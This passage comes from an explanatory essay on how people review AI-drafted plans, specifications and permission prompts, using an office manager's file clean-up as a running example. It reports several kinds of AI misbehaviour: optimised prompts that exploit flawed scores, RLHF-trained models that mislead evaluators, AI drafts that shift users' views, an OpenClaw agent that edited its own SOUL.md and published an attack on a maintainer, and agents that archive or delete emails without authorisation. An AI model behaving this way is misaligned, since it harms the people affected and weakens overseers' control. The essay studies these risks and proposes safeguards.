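In step 2, GEPA chooses among prompts that are the best so far on at least one task, and favours those that lead on many. This retains unusual but promising prompts, whereas a simpler search would keep refining an early leader. *GEPA* (2025) reports that the method beat a standard form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

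This can work even if most of the second model's revisions are useless, as long as some are better and the score identifies them. The optimiser's ability to discard bad revisions probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of self-written skill, because an agent that writes a skill in one go has to get it right the first time.

### When the score is wrong

An optimiser will also make changes to a prompt that nobody wants if the score rewards them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) set up three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, simulated users asked whether a delusional belief was true, such as whether new streetlights were watching them. The score rewarded the model for agreeing with users whose history showed that they trusted AI, and for giving sceptical users a sensible answer. The researchers also measured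 what they actually wanted, but did not show this second measure to the optimiser, GEPA. As GEPA raised the flawed score, the second measure generally fell.

It helps that people can read the instructions, which is some encouragement for those who favour reviewing drafts. The optimised prompts often described the bad strategy plainly and in detail, while models that learned the same tricks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their reasoning. When Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete the offending passages, the bad behaviour decreased and the second measure recovered.

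But the experiment made the passages fairly easy to find. In most runs the researchers had asked the optimiser to look for exploits, and they told the clean-up model exactly which exploit to remove. An ordinary reviewer would have only the prompt and a rising score. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that reliable improvement needs evidence of quality that is independent of the score, and most reviewers don't have any.

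Suppose the office manager's agent optimised its own instructions, using the monthly storage bill as the score. The best-scoring prompt would tell it to delete everything. If someone added a penalty for deleting any file that a person had opened in the past year, the search would produce something like the agent's original plan. Only a penalty for deleting legal records would protect them, and whoever set the score would have to know that the firm must keep them. Optimisation can phrase an instruction well, but it is very little help to someone who hasn't worked out what the instruction should achieve.

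### What a proof leaves out

A tool called a verifier can try to prove that code meets a formal specification for every possible input. A proof is a much stronger guarantee than a good score on some examples, so a formal specification may seem to avoid this problem.

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output *b* be in order, meaning *b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*j*] whenever position *i* comes before position *j*. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the verifier will prove that it does, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order.

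The missing clause is that the output must contain each item as many times as the input does. Requiring only the same numbers would allow the output [1, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2], which is in order but has lost one of the 2s.

Let *W* be the set of input and output pairs that the user wants to allow, and *S* the set that the specification allows. A proof shows that everything the program does falls within *S*. This guarantees that the program does what the user wants only if *S* lies inside *W*. If *S* also contains pairs outside *W*, as in the sorting example, the specification is too weak. If it excludes pairs that belong to *W*, it is too strong. (Researchers use "soundness" and "completeness" for these two properties, but disagree about which is which.) People usually notice when a specification is too strong, because correct code fails to verify, but they can miss one that is too weak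 because the proof still succeeds.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) assembled 182 small programs whose formal specifications did not match their English descriptions. The verifier accepted all 182. They chose the programs to have this property, so the result isn't a failure rate, but it shows that a verifier cannot catch this type of error, because it never receives the English description.

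The clause left out of a specification may also be the hardest to prove. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes groups of students who tried to verify sorting programs. Every group whose specification didn't contradict itself could prove that the output was in order, but the hardest part was proving that it held the same items as the input. Someone who writes both the specification and the proof can therefore make the proof much easier by requiring less in the specification.

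An AI can write a specification that is too weak, whether or not anyone intends it. *VeriContest* (2026) describes two models' attempts at a program to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7's program passed verification, but its specification only required the result to contain two entries. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification, but its program failed verification. Judging the models by successful proofs would therefore have favored the one with the worse specification.

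### How often the specifications are complete

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write formal specifications for 581 problems from programming contests. They checked each specification against known right and wrong answers, including cases that contestants had invented to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%.

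A quick check would often miss the errors. GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 77% of problems when the researchers tested only whether its specifications accepted valid inputs and right answers. It passed on 58% when they also tested whether the specifications rejected invalid inputs and wrong answers. The model usually understood the problems well enough to solve them. It could write a correct program for 153 problems in one group of 187 for which it had written a wrong specification. It also judged its own work poorly, approving 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

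Everyday software often lacks the careful descriptions that come with contest problems. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) took 420 functions from 121 open-source projects and asked models to specify what should be true after each function runs. They counted a specification as correct if the working code never violated it in tests, and as complete if it also caught every planted bug, of which there were about 24 per function. GPT-5's specifications were correct 48% of the time and complete 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were correct 63% of the time and complete 21% of the time, so about two-thirds of its correct specifications missed at least one planted bug.

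This standard is demanding, because a specification that catches 23 of 24 bugs fails it. But not all the gaps were obscure. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which a correct specification had missed a bug. In 78% of them, the specification said too little about the function's return value, for instance by giving only its type or a rough range. Such a specification looks reasonable, and everything in it is true. More than a third of the 50 cases involved simple values such as single numbers.

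Existing code can also mislead a model describing what the code should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement together with a faulty program. Human analysts examined 50 of the specifications GPT-5.4-mini wrote and judged 14 correct, 14 misled by the faulty code, 11 too weak and 9 simply wrong. Coding agents are in a similar position when they draft a plan from a project that already has bugs.

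Results are much better when the model has tests that show the right answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) combined Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 and got 98.2% of 110 moderately complex programs to verify, after two attempts on average. The tests exposed weak specifications, including some for which the proof had already succeeded.

Models newer than these probably write more complete specifications, and people leave things out too. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample from a large collection of specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some of these came from bad translation by AI, and others from incomplete specifications written by people.

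Human experts can also miss the gap when they review a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification that required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". An automatic check then found that it would also accept an empty list, because it never required the result to include *all* the common elements. People without the reviewers' expertise may struggle to read such a specification at all.

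### Asking about examples

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses "intent formalization" to mean turning what a user informally wants into something a computer can check, from a single test to a full specification. He argues that the main difficulty is validation, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. A request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing both, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Reasoning about the code can't settle which one the user meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) makes the same point formally. A computer can't check that the specification, *S*, equals what the user wants, *W*, because only the user knows *W*.

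She may not be able to write *W* down, but she can usually recognise whether a case belongs to it. A system called TiCoder uses this ability by generating several candidate programs, finding inputs on which they give different results, and asking the user whether a given result is right. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. She answers no, and it discards the candidates that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short problems, but the improvement is large, and the developers also found the work less tiring.

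Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses a different check, in which one model translates the formal specification back into plain English without access to the original request, so the request can't influence the translation. A second model then compares the two English texts. Averaged over matching and mismatched specifications in one formal language, claimcheck judged 93.1% correctly. A single model given the request and the specification together was right on 84.0%, or 88.9% with a list of things to look out for. Claimcheck would have caught the sorting error, because "the output is in order" covers only part of what "sort this list" means.

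It would help the office manager less. Suppose her agent wrote a formal specification that allows it to delete a file only if nobody has opened the file for a year. A verifier could prove that the clean-up program complies, and the back-translation would be accurate. Comparing that translation with her request to cut storage costs might well reveal nothing wrong, because neither the request nor the specification mentions legal records.

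AI-written instructions are most likely to be good when they can be checked against something external, such as a test suite, a reliable score or an expert's knowledge of the field. An agent can then produce many versions quickly and keep the best, and there is good evidence that it can outperform human authors. If a draft omits a fact that only the reviewer knows, better writing may make things worse, because careful steps and an attached proof give her less reason to think that anything is missing.

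Questions about examples could still help her. If the agent asked whether it should delete the 2019 payroll file, she would probably say no, which would reveal the rule about legal records. TiCoder, however, asks only about cases on which its candidates disagree, so it would not ask about old payroll files if every candidate deletes them. She would do better to choose a dozen real files herself, from different departments, and ask what the plan would do with each one.

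## Whether the draft changes what the person wants

Testing a plan on a dozen real files works only if the office manager has her own idea of what should happen to them. If she reads the plan first, she may come to see its one-year rule as the obvious way to sort old files. Even if her wishes stay the same, the plan may leave her to choose between a purge and doing nothing when she would have preferred something in between.

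### Why approving is weaker than choosing

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies what happens when one side writes a proposal and the other can only accept or refuse it. In its main example, a public agency proposes a budget and residents vote on it in a local referendum. If they vote no, the budget falls back to a level fixed by law, such as last year's figure or zero. Romer and Rosenthal call the side that writes the proposal the agenda setter.

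The same reasoning applies to one person and one agent. Suppose the office manager wants to clear out 50% of the firm's old files, and the existing routine clears 20%. If clearing too much is as bad for her as clearing too little, her satisfaction with clearing *x*% can be scored as −|*x* − 50|. Refusing the agent's plan leaves her at 20%, which scores −30. Clearing 80% also scores −30, so she will accept any plan that clears from 20% to 80% (assuming she says yes when indifferent).

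Suppose the agent aims to clear 90% because it is working to reduce the storage bill. The most she would approve is 80%, so it proposes that. She approves and ends up no better off than if she had never asked, though she would have picked 50% if given a free choice.

The result depends heavily on what happens if she refuses:

| Cleared if she refuses | Plans she would accept | Plan the agent proposes | Distance from her ideal |
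|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% to 95% | 90% | 40 points |
| 20% | 20% to 80% | 80% | 30 points |
| 40% | 40% to 60% | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 50% only | No change | 0 points |

The agenda setter can get more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse condition, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one. They also reach the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if an agency can raise some tax without asking them, because voting no would no longer mean losing the service altogether.

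All of this can happen even when the proposer is honest and unselfish. Romer and Rosenthal have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe the community needs a bigger school budget.

### What an agent's user can do that a voter can't

The model assumes a single vote, a proposer who knows exactly what the voters want, and no rival proposals. An agent rarely knows its user's preferences that well. It might propose 85% and be refused, or it might aim for the 50% she wants, since developers train agents to be helpful. The model therefore applies best when something moves the draft away from what she wants, such as a crude cost target or the developer's commercial interests.

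The biggest difference is that the manager can usually revise the plan. Legislatures consider some bills under a closed rule, which means members must accept or reject the bill as it stands, and others under an open rule, which lets them amend it. Most plan modes work like an open rule. If the manager tells the agent to clear only half the files, she gets her 50%, and the agent's advantage disappears.

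But revising takes effort. One engineer told Felder and colleagues that it was "quite a lot of work" when an agent failed to apply his revisions. Suppose the effort of getting the plan changed is as bad for the manager as missing her ideal by 10 points. She will then accept any plan between 40% and 60%, so the agent can get 60%. Revision this easy helps her as much as raising the fallback from 20% to 40%. She could also ask for a rival draft, which the model rules out.

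The manager is worse off than the voters in one respect. The law sets what happens if the voters refuse, but the manager may learn what happens if she refuses from the agent's draft. If the draft exaggerates how soon the folder will fill up, refusing will look worse to her than it is, and she will accept a more drastic purge.

Romer and Rosenthal also assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Suppose that reading the plan moves the manager's ideal from 50% to 60%. She will now accept anything from 20% to 100%, so the agent can get its preferred 90% approved, which misses her new ideal by 30 points, while doing nothing misses it by 40. By her original standard, 90% is worse than doing nothing, because it misses by 40 points instead of 30. The right to revise doesn't help her, because she no longer wants the original 50%.

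Her new preference isn't necessarily a mistake. The plan may have taught her that old files cost more than she thought. The change is harder to defend if the plan's order or wording caused it and she would reject it on reflection.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The best evidence that AI drafts can change people's views comes from experiments on writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had set it up to argue to some that social media is good for society and to the rest that it is bad.

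People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as those who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explained some of this, since the people who finished fastest were influenced the most, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences were influenced too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in opinion were fairly small, about a fifth of a standard deviation each way.

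Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at how this happens. They gave 19 new participants a similar assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

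Many of the writers stopped working out their own opinions and instead considered whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Writers often reworded a suggestion but kept its main idea. Some who rejected a suggestion then wrote a rebuttal to it, so it still determined their topic. The writers felt in control because they could change or delete anything, but Bhat and colleagues point out that "they could not choose which AI ideas they saw".

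In the larger set of sessions, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the post by 3.97. This would raise a 20% chance of mentioning loneliness, for example, to about 50%. For text that people wrote entirely themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had already written. Someone writing about loneliness was therefore more likely to see suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and there too people wrote more about the topics their assistant favoured.

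The office manager does much the same if she changes only the plan's cut-off date, because the agent came up with the idea of sorting files by when they were last opened.

### Larger experiments and the trouble with warnings

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments, published in 2026 by a team that included several of the same researchers, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's words.

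One group in that experiment read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing but got no suggestions as they wrote. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions. A reviewer who reads a finished plan is like this group, so a plan may influence her less than these experiments imply. Working out a plan with an agent over several messages is closer to writing with the assistant. Still, text that people only read can affect them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports such an effect from the summaries that search engines show with their results.

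In the second experiment, researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

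Warnings have worked better elsewhere. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified items with the help of a biased AI system. In two of them, people who knew that the system made errors followed its bad advice less often and picked up less of its bias. In the third, a general warning didn't stop people from following bad advice while using the system, but it did reduce the bias in their later, unaided decisions. These tasks had right answers, which may make a warning easier to act on than when people are forming an opinion.

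A warning can also make people resist good advice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about a policy question. ChatGPT was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view, and it persuaded people less when they had first read that its training data favoured the other political party. A manager who distrusted every plan in this way would reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

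Recording an opinion first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest reviewers do, only partly protects it from the draft's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the system disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Still, a manager who has written down "clear about half" can see when her opinion has changed and ask herself why.

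The writing experiments used deliberately one-sided assistants and measured only short-term effects on social and political opinions. A plan for tidying a folder isn't political, and the agent drafting it normally hasn't been told to push one side. The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, in which analysts usually chose what their agent favoured, is closer to the manager's situation. But it measured what the analysts chose, and people can go along with a recommendation without changing their minds. It is well established that AI text can move opinions, but much less clear how often an ordinary plan changes what its reviewer wants.

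### The plans people prefer and the plans that help

If people generally preferred better plans, a draft that won them over would usually be a good one. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer the plans that help them more, using 126 participants and 300 multi-step questions in mathematics and trivia. Language models wrote two plans for each question. Participants said which plan they thought would help them more, then had to answer the question with one of the two, picked at random.

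Balepur and colleagues collected 5,584 comparisons of plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one. They counted a plan as more helpful if people answered faster and more accurately with it, after adjusting for differences in skill. People's preferences identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants did about equally well with plans they had personally preferred and plans they had not, so differences in personal style don't explain the result.

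People tended to prefer plans that were short and repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted whether a plan helped. The researchers examined 129 cases in which people preferred the less helpful plan. They inferred that people had missed unexpected flaws, been misled by superficially appealing steps, or avoided an unfamiliar method.

The test was hard because the researchers had checked the quality of all the plans, and people did better with them than with no plan. Choosing between a good plan and a terrible one would be easier. The participants also carried out the plans themselves, whereas an agent will carry out the office manager's plan. Her judgement may be even less reliable than theirs, because she has to predict what will work for software.

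### Training on approval

The gap between preferred and helpful plans matters more if developers train models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

Suppose that reviewers approve 90% of sound plans, 75% of flawed plans that are well presented, and 40% of flawed plans that are badly presented. A model that writes flawed, badly presented plans can gain 50 percentage points of approval by learning to fix the flaws, or 35 by learning to present them better. If presentation is much easier to learn, training may well improve presentation first. And if reviewers can't see a certain kind of flaw, fixing it doesn't raise the model's approval rate.

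Mitchell and colleagues warned of such a training loop but did not show that it had happened. An earlier experiment had produced part of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after training from human feedback on reading questions and programming problems, models became better at persuading human evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. These models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong work also rose far less than it did after ordinary training. On the reading questions, the models had learned to find the right answer but not to explain it, so evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming problems, evaluators became more confident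 and better at judging how far to trust the code.

This is fairly good news for programming, where developers can often reward a model for passing tests, but less encouraging for plans. Tests can't measure whether clearing 80% of the files is what the manager wants, so developers who want to reward good plans have more reason to rely on someone's opinion of them.

Later work suggests that the incentive extends to plans. Balepur and colleagues tested whether six reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, could pick which of their plans helped people. None did so reliably, and the reward models gave higher scores to plans that people preferred than to plans that helped. A model trained on those scores might therefore learn to write plans that only look helpful, though Balepur and colleagues did not train one.

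Approval is also weaker evidence of what someone wants than it appears. When the office manager accepts a plan to clear 80% of the files, this shows only that she likes the plan at least as much as refusing it. Her ideal could be 50% or 80%. A developer who treats her approval as proof of a good plan will reward the agent for proposing to clear as many files as she would tolerate.

### Satisfying a wish by changing it

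Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system can influence what people intend. They object that many researchers treat intentions as fixed when they define a safe AI system as one that does what people intend.

Suppose developers score an agent on how closely its results match what the manager wants. If she wants 50% cleared and the agent has cleared 80%, it can improve its score by restoring some files or by persuading her that 80% was right. If persuasion is easier, training may favour it, even though nobody designed the agent to manipulate her, everything it tells her is true, and she ends up completely satisfied.

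Mitelut and colleagues simulated AI systems recommending actions to people. Systems that could affect people's values sometimes changed those people's goals drastically, even though the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The researchers therefore want developers to measure and protect people's ability to set their own goals, separately from measuring how well a system satisfies those goals. They also suggest fixed limits on how much a system may influence people's values.

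One reply is that anyone who asks an agent for help also intends to keep control of her own goals, so an agent that really followed her intentions would leave those goals alone. Mitelut and colleagues answer that developers should make this requirement explicit, because a system under pressure to satisfy preferences may not respect it otherwise. That is sensible, but simulations of people in simple environments are weak evidence of how far real people would drift. Colleagues, habits and other sources of information may also pull real people back.

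### When the agent proposes the goal

An agent that waits for a request can influence how the manager reaches her goal, but she has chosen the subject. An agent that suggests goals also influences which subjects come up. In politics, a committee that can stop a proposal from reaching a vote has a similar advantage, known as gatekeeping power.

The power is weaker here, because the manager can still think of her own tasks and give them to the agent. But her attention is limited. Suppose a proactive assistant sends her three suggestions a week, all about saving money, because bills are easy for it to measure. She might accept each one for good reasons and never check whether the firm keeps its legal records properly. Reviewing her approvals wouldn't reveal the problem, since each was reasonable in itself.

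Always-on assistants such as OpenAI's Dots make this more likely, because they can look for things to suggest while their users are busy with something else. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Northeastern University's Bau Lab, describes how agents built on the open-source program OpenClaw work. Each has its own workspace, files and memory, and keeps running whether or not its user is talking to it. It also adapts itself, for example by installing tools it needs.

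Proactive suggestions can be very useful, particularly to someone who doesn't know what an agent can do. An assistant that noticed the missing retention policy would have helped the manager a great deal. She could ask it to include some suggestions unrelated to cost, or list her own priorities before reading the assistant's.

### Agents that rewrite their own character

Some agents can also edit the files that shape what they propose. OpenClaw agents have a context file called SOUL.md that describes the agent's character in ordinary language.

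In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a long attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, after he rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes the operator's account at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

The operator describes the project as "a kind of social experiment". The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog about its work so that the operator could follow along without getting messages. The operator says they gave very little guidance, usually in replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they did not tell the agent to attack Shambaugh, did not read the post before it went up,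 and don't know why the agent wrote it. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional".

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" if the agent was right. The file ended with the words "This file is yours to evolve", and the agent was supposed to tell the user about any changes. According to Shambaugh, the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had been added or changed.

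Nobody has verified this account, and it doesn't establish whether the agent wrote any of the combative lines. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent edited or added to the rest. He puts the chance that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a person was pretending to be an AI agent at 5%.

Whoever wrote the lines, the arrangement gave the operator weak control. The file included an instruction to report changes, but none to get permission for them. An operator who hardly reads the agent's messages could easily miss these reports. Several small edits could also add up to a character that the operator would never have approved all at once. A dated record of every change would at least have shown who wrote what, and requiring approval for changes to this one file would have taken very little of the operator's time.

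Memory files can drift less noticeably. Suppose the office manager approves the 80% purge and her agent notes that she prefers aggressive clean-ups. The agent bases its next plan on that note and proposes 80% again, and her second approval seems to confirm the first. After a year, the file may describe a preference she didn't have before the agent proposed the purge. She can prevent this by occasionally reading the notes and deleting any that record only what she tolerated.

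### Asking a model about its own rules

Companies have begun to consult AI models about the documents meant to govern those models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long statement of the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and asks Claude models for feedback on it.

Claude's constitution reverses the usual roles, because Anthropic writes the text and Claude gives its opinion. But the text affects Claude far more directly than a plan affects the office manager, since training on the constitution is supposed to make Claude agree with it. Anthropic says in the document that it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right, because training shapes that endorsement. It does want to know where Claude disagrees, and says that its decisions could change as a result.

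When training makes a model likely to endorse a constitution regardless of its quality, the model's objections deserve more weight than its endorsements. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trained model would endorse a good constitution 99% of the time and a flawed one 95% of the time. If Anthropic initially thought its document was equally likely to be good or flawed, an endorsement would raise the probability that it was good from 50% to only 51%, while an objection would lower it to about 17%.

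An objection could still be mistaken or reflect an accident of training. If Anthropic adopts a model's suggested wording, the model has helped draft its own instructions, so Anthropic's staff have to review that wording as carefully as the manager should review her agent's plan. They could get somewhat better evidence by consulting a model before training it on the new text, although earlier versions of the document may already have shaped its answers.

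## Whether the approved text governs what is then done

Suppose the office manager notices that the draft makes no exception for legal records, adds one, and approves a plan that she understands and wants. Her approval controls what happens only if the agent then does what she approved, a property called binding. Binding can fail because the description on her screen differs from the real action, or because the action changes after she approves it.

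### What you see is what you sign

Engineers who worked on digital signatures met this problem long before AI agents. A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from the exact data in a document, so anyone can later check whether the document has changed. But the signer never sees that data, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues pointed out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. She sees one possible representation of it that a program has drawn on her screen. If the program is faulty or someone has tampered with it, she may read one contract and sign another. The safeguard against this is called "what you see is what you sign".

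An ordinary computer can't easily ensure that what a user sees is what they sign. Josang and Alfayyadh argued in *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008) that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to establish that the computer is sound. Some banks and makers of hardware wallets, which store the keys to digital currency, therefore use a separate trusted display that takes the payment details directly from the transaction and bypasses the software on the user's computer.

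Weng adapts this idea to permission prompts that rely on the agent's own summary, calls the missing property Consent Integrity and gives it four conditions:

1. The rendering is truthful. A trusted component outside the agent describes the action by examining the action itself, and does not rely on the agent's account.
2. The description is faithful. It includes the facts that matter for security, such as whether the action sends data over the network, reads passwords or destroys something irreversibly.
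3. The channel is trusted. The agent cannot alter the prompt, cover it or answer it.
4. The approval binds to execution. No other action can run under it.

Suppose the manager's agent summarises a command as "Tidy up old files". Under this design, a separate component would examine the command and show her that it permanently deletes files from the shared folder. She could still read the agent's summary, labelled as untrusted. When she approved the command, the component would calculate a short code from its exact text and would not run any command that gave a different code.

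The description has to come from outside the agent because the prompt is meant as a check on the agent. Weng is mainly concerned with agents that an attacker has taken over, but an honest agent can also misdescribe its actions. If it wrongly believes that its delete command covers only old invoices, its summary will repeat the mistake.

People can understand the account number and amount in a bank transfer they approve, but they may not understand an agent's command until a program has translated it. No program can translate every command. Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee, under which the component must mark whatever it cannot explain as "uninspectable" and never present it as safe.

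### What an honest display costs

Weng tested a prototype on two public collections of commands. One contains 1,330 known abuses of ordinary programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and passed the other 10.0% as harmless. It raised about two-thirds of those flags only because it could not determine what the command would do. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable.

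Both results depend on the prototype's list of trusted programs. Every abuse it missed used a program on the list, and it marked most of the ordinary commands uninspectable only because their programs were not on it. Shortening the list would let fewer abuses through but interrupt people more often, which risks approval fatigue.

The 87.0% figure probably overstates the interruptions for any one user. The collection covers thousands of programs, many of them rare, while most people use the same few every day. A list fitted to one person's work could cause fewer interruptions, although every program on it could still be a gap.

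Much of the design was also assumed and not built. Weng's prototype analyses commands, describes them and checks that the command submitted is the one approved. It does not force every action to pass through it, so an agent with another way to run commands would avoid the check entirely. The prototype also has no protected channel for showing prompts and collecting answers, and Weng did not try it with a commercial agent.

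Even a finished version would guarantee only that the display is accurate, and the reviewer might still misunderstand it. Working out what a command will do is much harder than comparing two numbers, yet *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (2016) cites a 2008 study in which 21% of attacks succeeded because users failed to notice that an account number had changed significantly.

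In September 2026, Wang reported that approvals can cover more than the text shown to the reviewer suggested, even when there is no attacker.

### Why plans bind less tightly than commands

A program can check a command by comparing it with the approved text character by character. The same comparison can confirm that nobody has altered a plan, but not that the agent is following it.

If the approved text is a single command, it permits only one action, and binding means that the agent runs that command. If the text is a plan, binding means that the agent takes only actions that the plan permits. Somebody has to interpret the plan to decide which actions those are, and during the job that is usually the agent.

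The manager's corrected plan allows the agent to delete files nobody has opened for a year, except records the law requires the firm to keep. The agent still has to decide whether a spare copy of a payroll record counts as one of those records. The plan doesn't settle this, and the manager may not have thought about it.

Circumstances can also change between approval and action. Suppose the manager approves the plan on Monday, an accountant opens a three-year-old invoice on Tuesday, and the agent deletes the files on Wednesday. If the manager approved Monday's list of files, the agent may delete the invoice. If she approved the one-year rule, the agent should keep it, which is probably what she would want. But if a colleague moves an old project into the shared folder on Tuesday, the rule will cover files that were not there when she approved it, so Monday's list would be safer.

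Agents can also depart from a plan when nothing has changed, as Liu and colleagues found when their coding agents skipped or reordered steps.

The manager could restrict the agent much more tightly by approving an exact list of forty thousand files, because a simple program could then block every other deletion, but she couldn't read the list properly. A plan is easier to review because it leaves out details, which the agent then has to fill in. As a reasonable compromise, she could approve the rule in plain words and have a separate program produce the exact list just before the deletion. That program could check the list against folders she has marked as protected, then block the agent from deleting anything not on the list.

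### When a departure becomes a breach

A departure is any difference between what the plan describes and what the agent does. A breach is an action that the reviewer's approval did not authorise. If the plan lists the departments in alphabetical order and the agent starts with the largest folder, that is a departure, but the manager probably wouldn't expect it to ask first. If the agent deletes newer files to reach the saving it forecast, that is a breach, even if nobody misses the files.

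In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) draw a similar boundary from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under that law, an agent must stay within the authority it receives, even if overstepping does no harm. In their opening example, Emily asks an AI agent which emails she could archive or delete. It gives her a list of recommendations, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. Although she has lost nothing important, she asked for suggestions, and the agent made the decision for her.

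Sometimes an agent ought to depart from the plan. Suppose a manager approves a plan to delete emails, and a regulator then writes to tell the firm to keep all its correspondence with one client. Deleting that client's emails would still match the approved text, but the manager approved it without knowing about the letter. An agent that has read the letter should leave those emails alone and tell her why. Holding back is usually within its authority, because she can approve the deletion later. However, stopping halfway can do damage in some jobs, such as moving a database.

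An agent can settle details that the reviewer left open, provided that its choices serve the purpose she approved and are easy to reverse. It needs fresh approval before it crosses a limit she set, affects people or data outside the plan, or does something irreversible that she did not clearly approve. It also needs fresh approval when a fact that the plan relied on turns out to be false, or when small departures from the plan add up to a large effect. If an emergency forces the agent to act before she can answer, it should take the most reversible step available and report it at once.

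People will still disagree about whether some actions go beyond an instruction. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of her performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. A human annotator thought this went beyond the instruction, while an AI judge treated the extra details as context.

### How often agents exceed their authority

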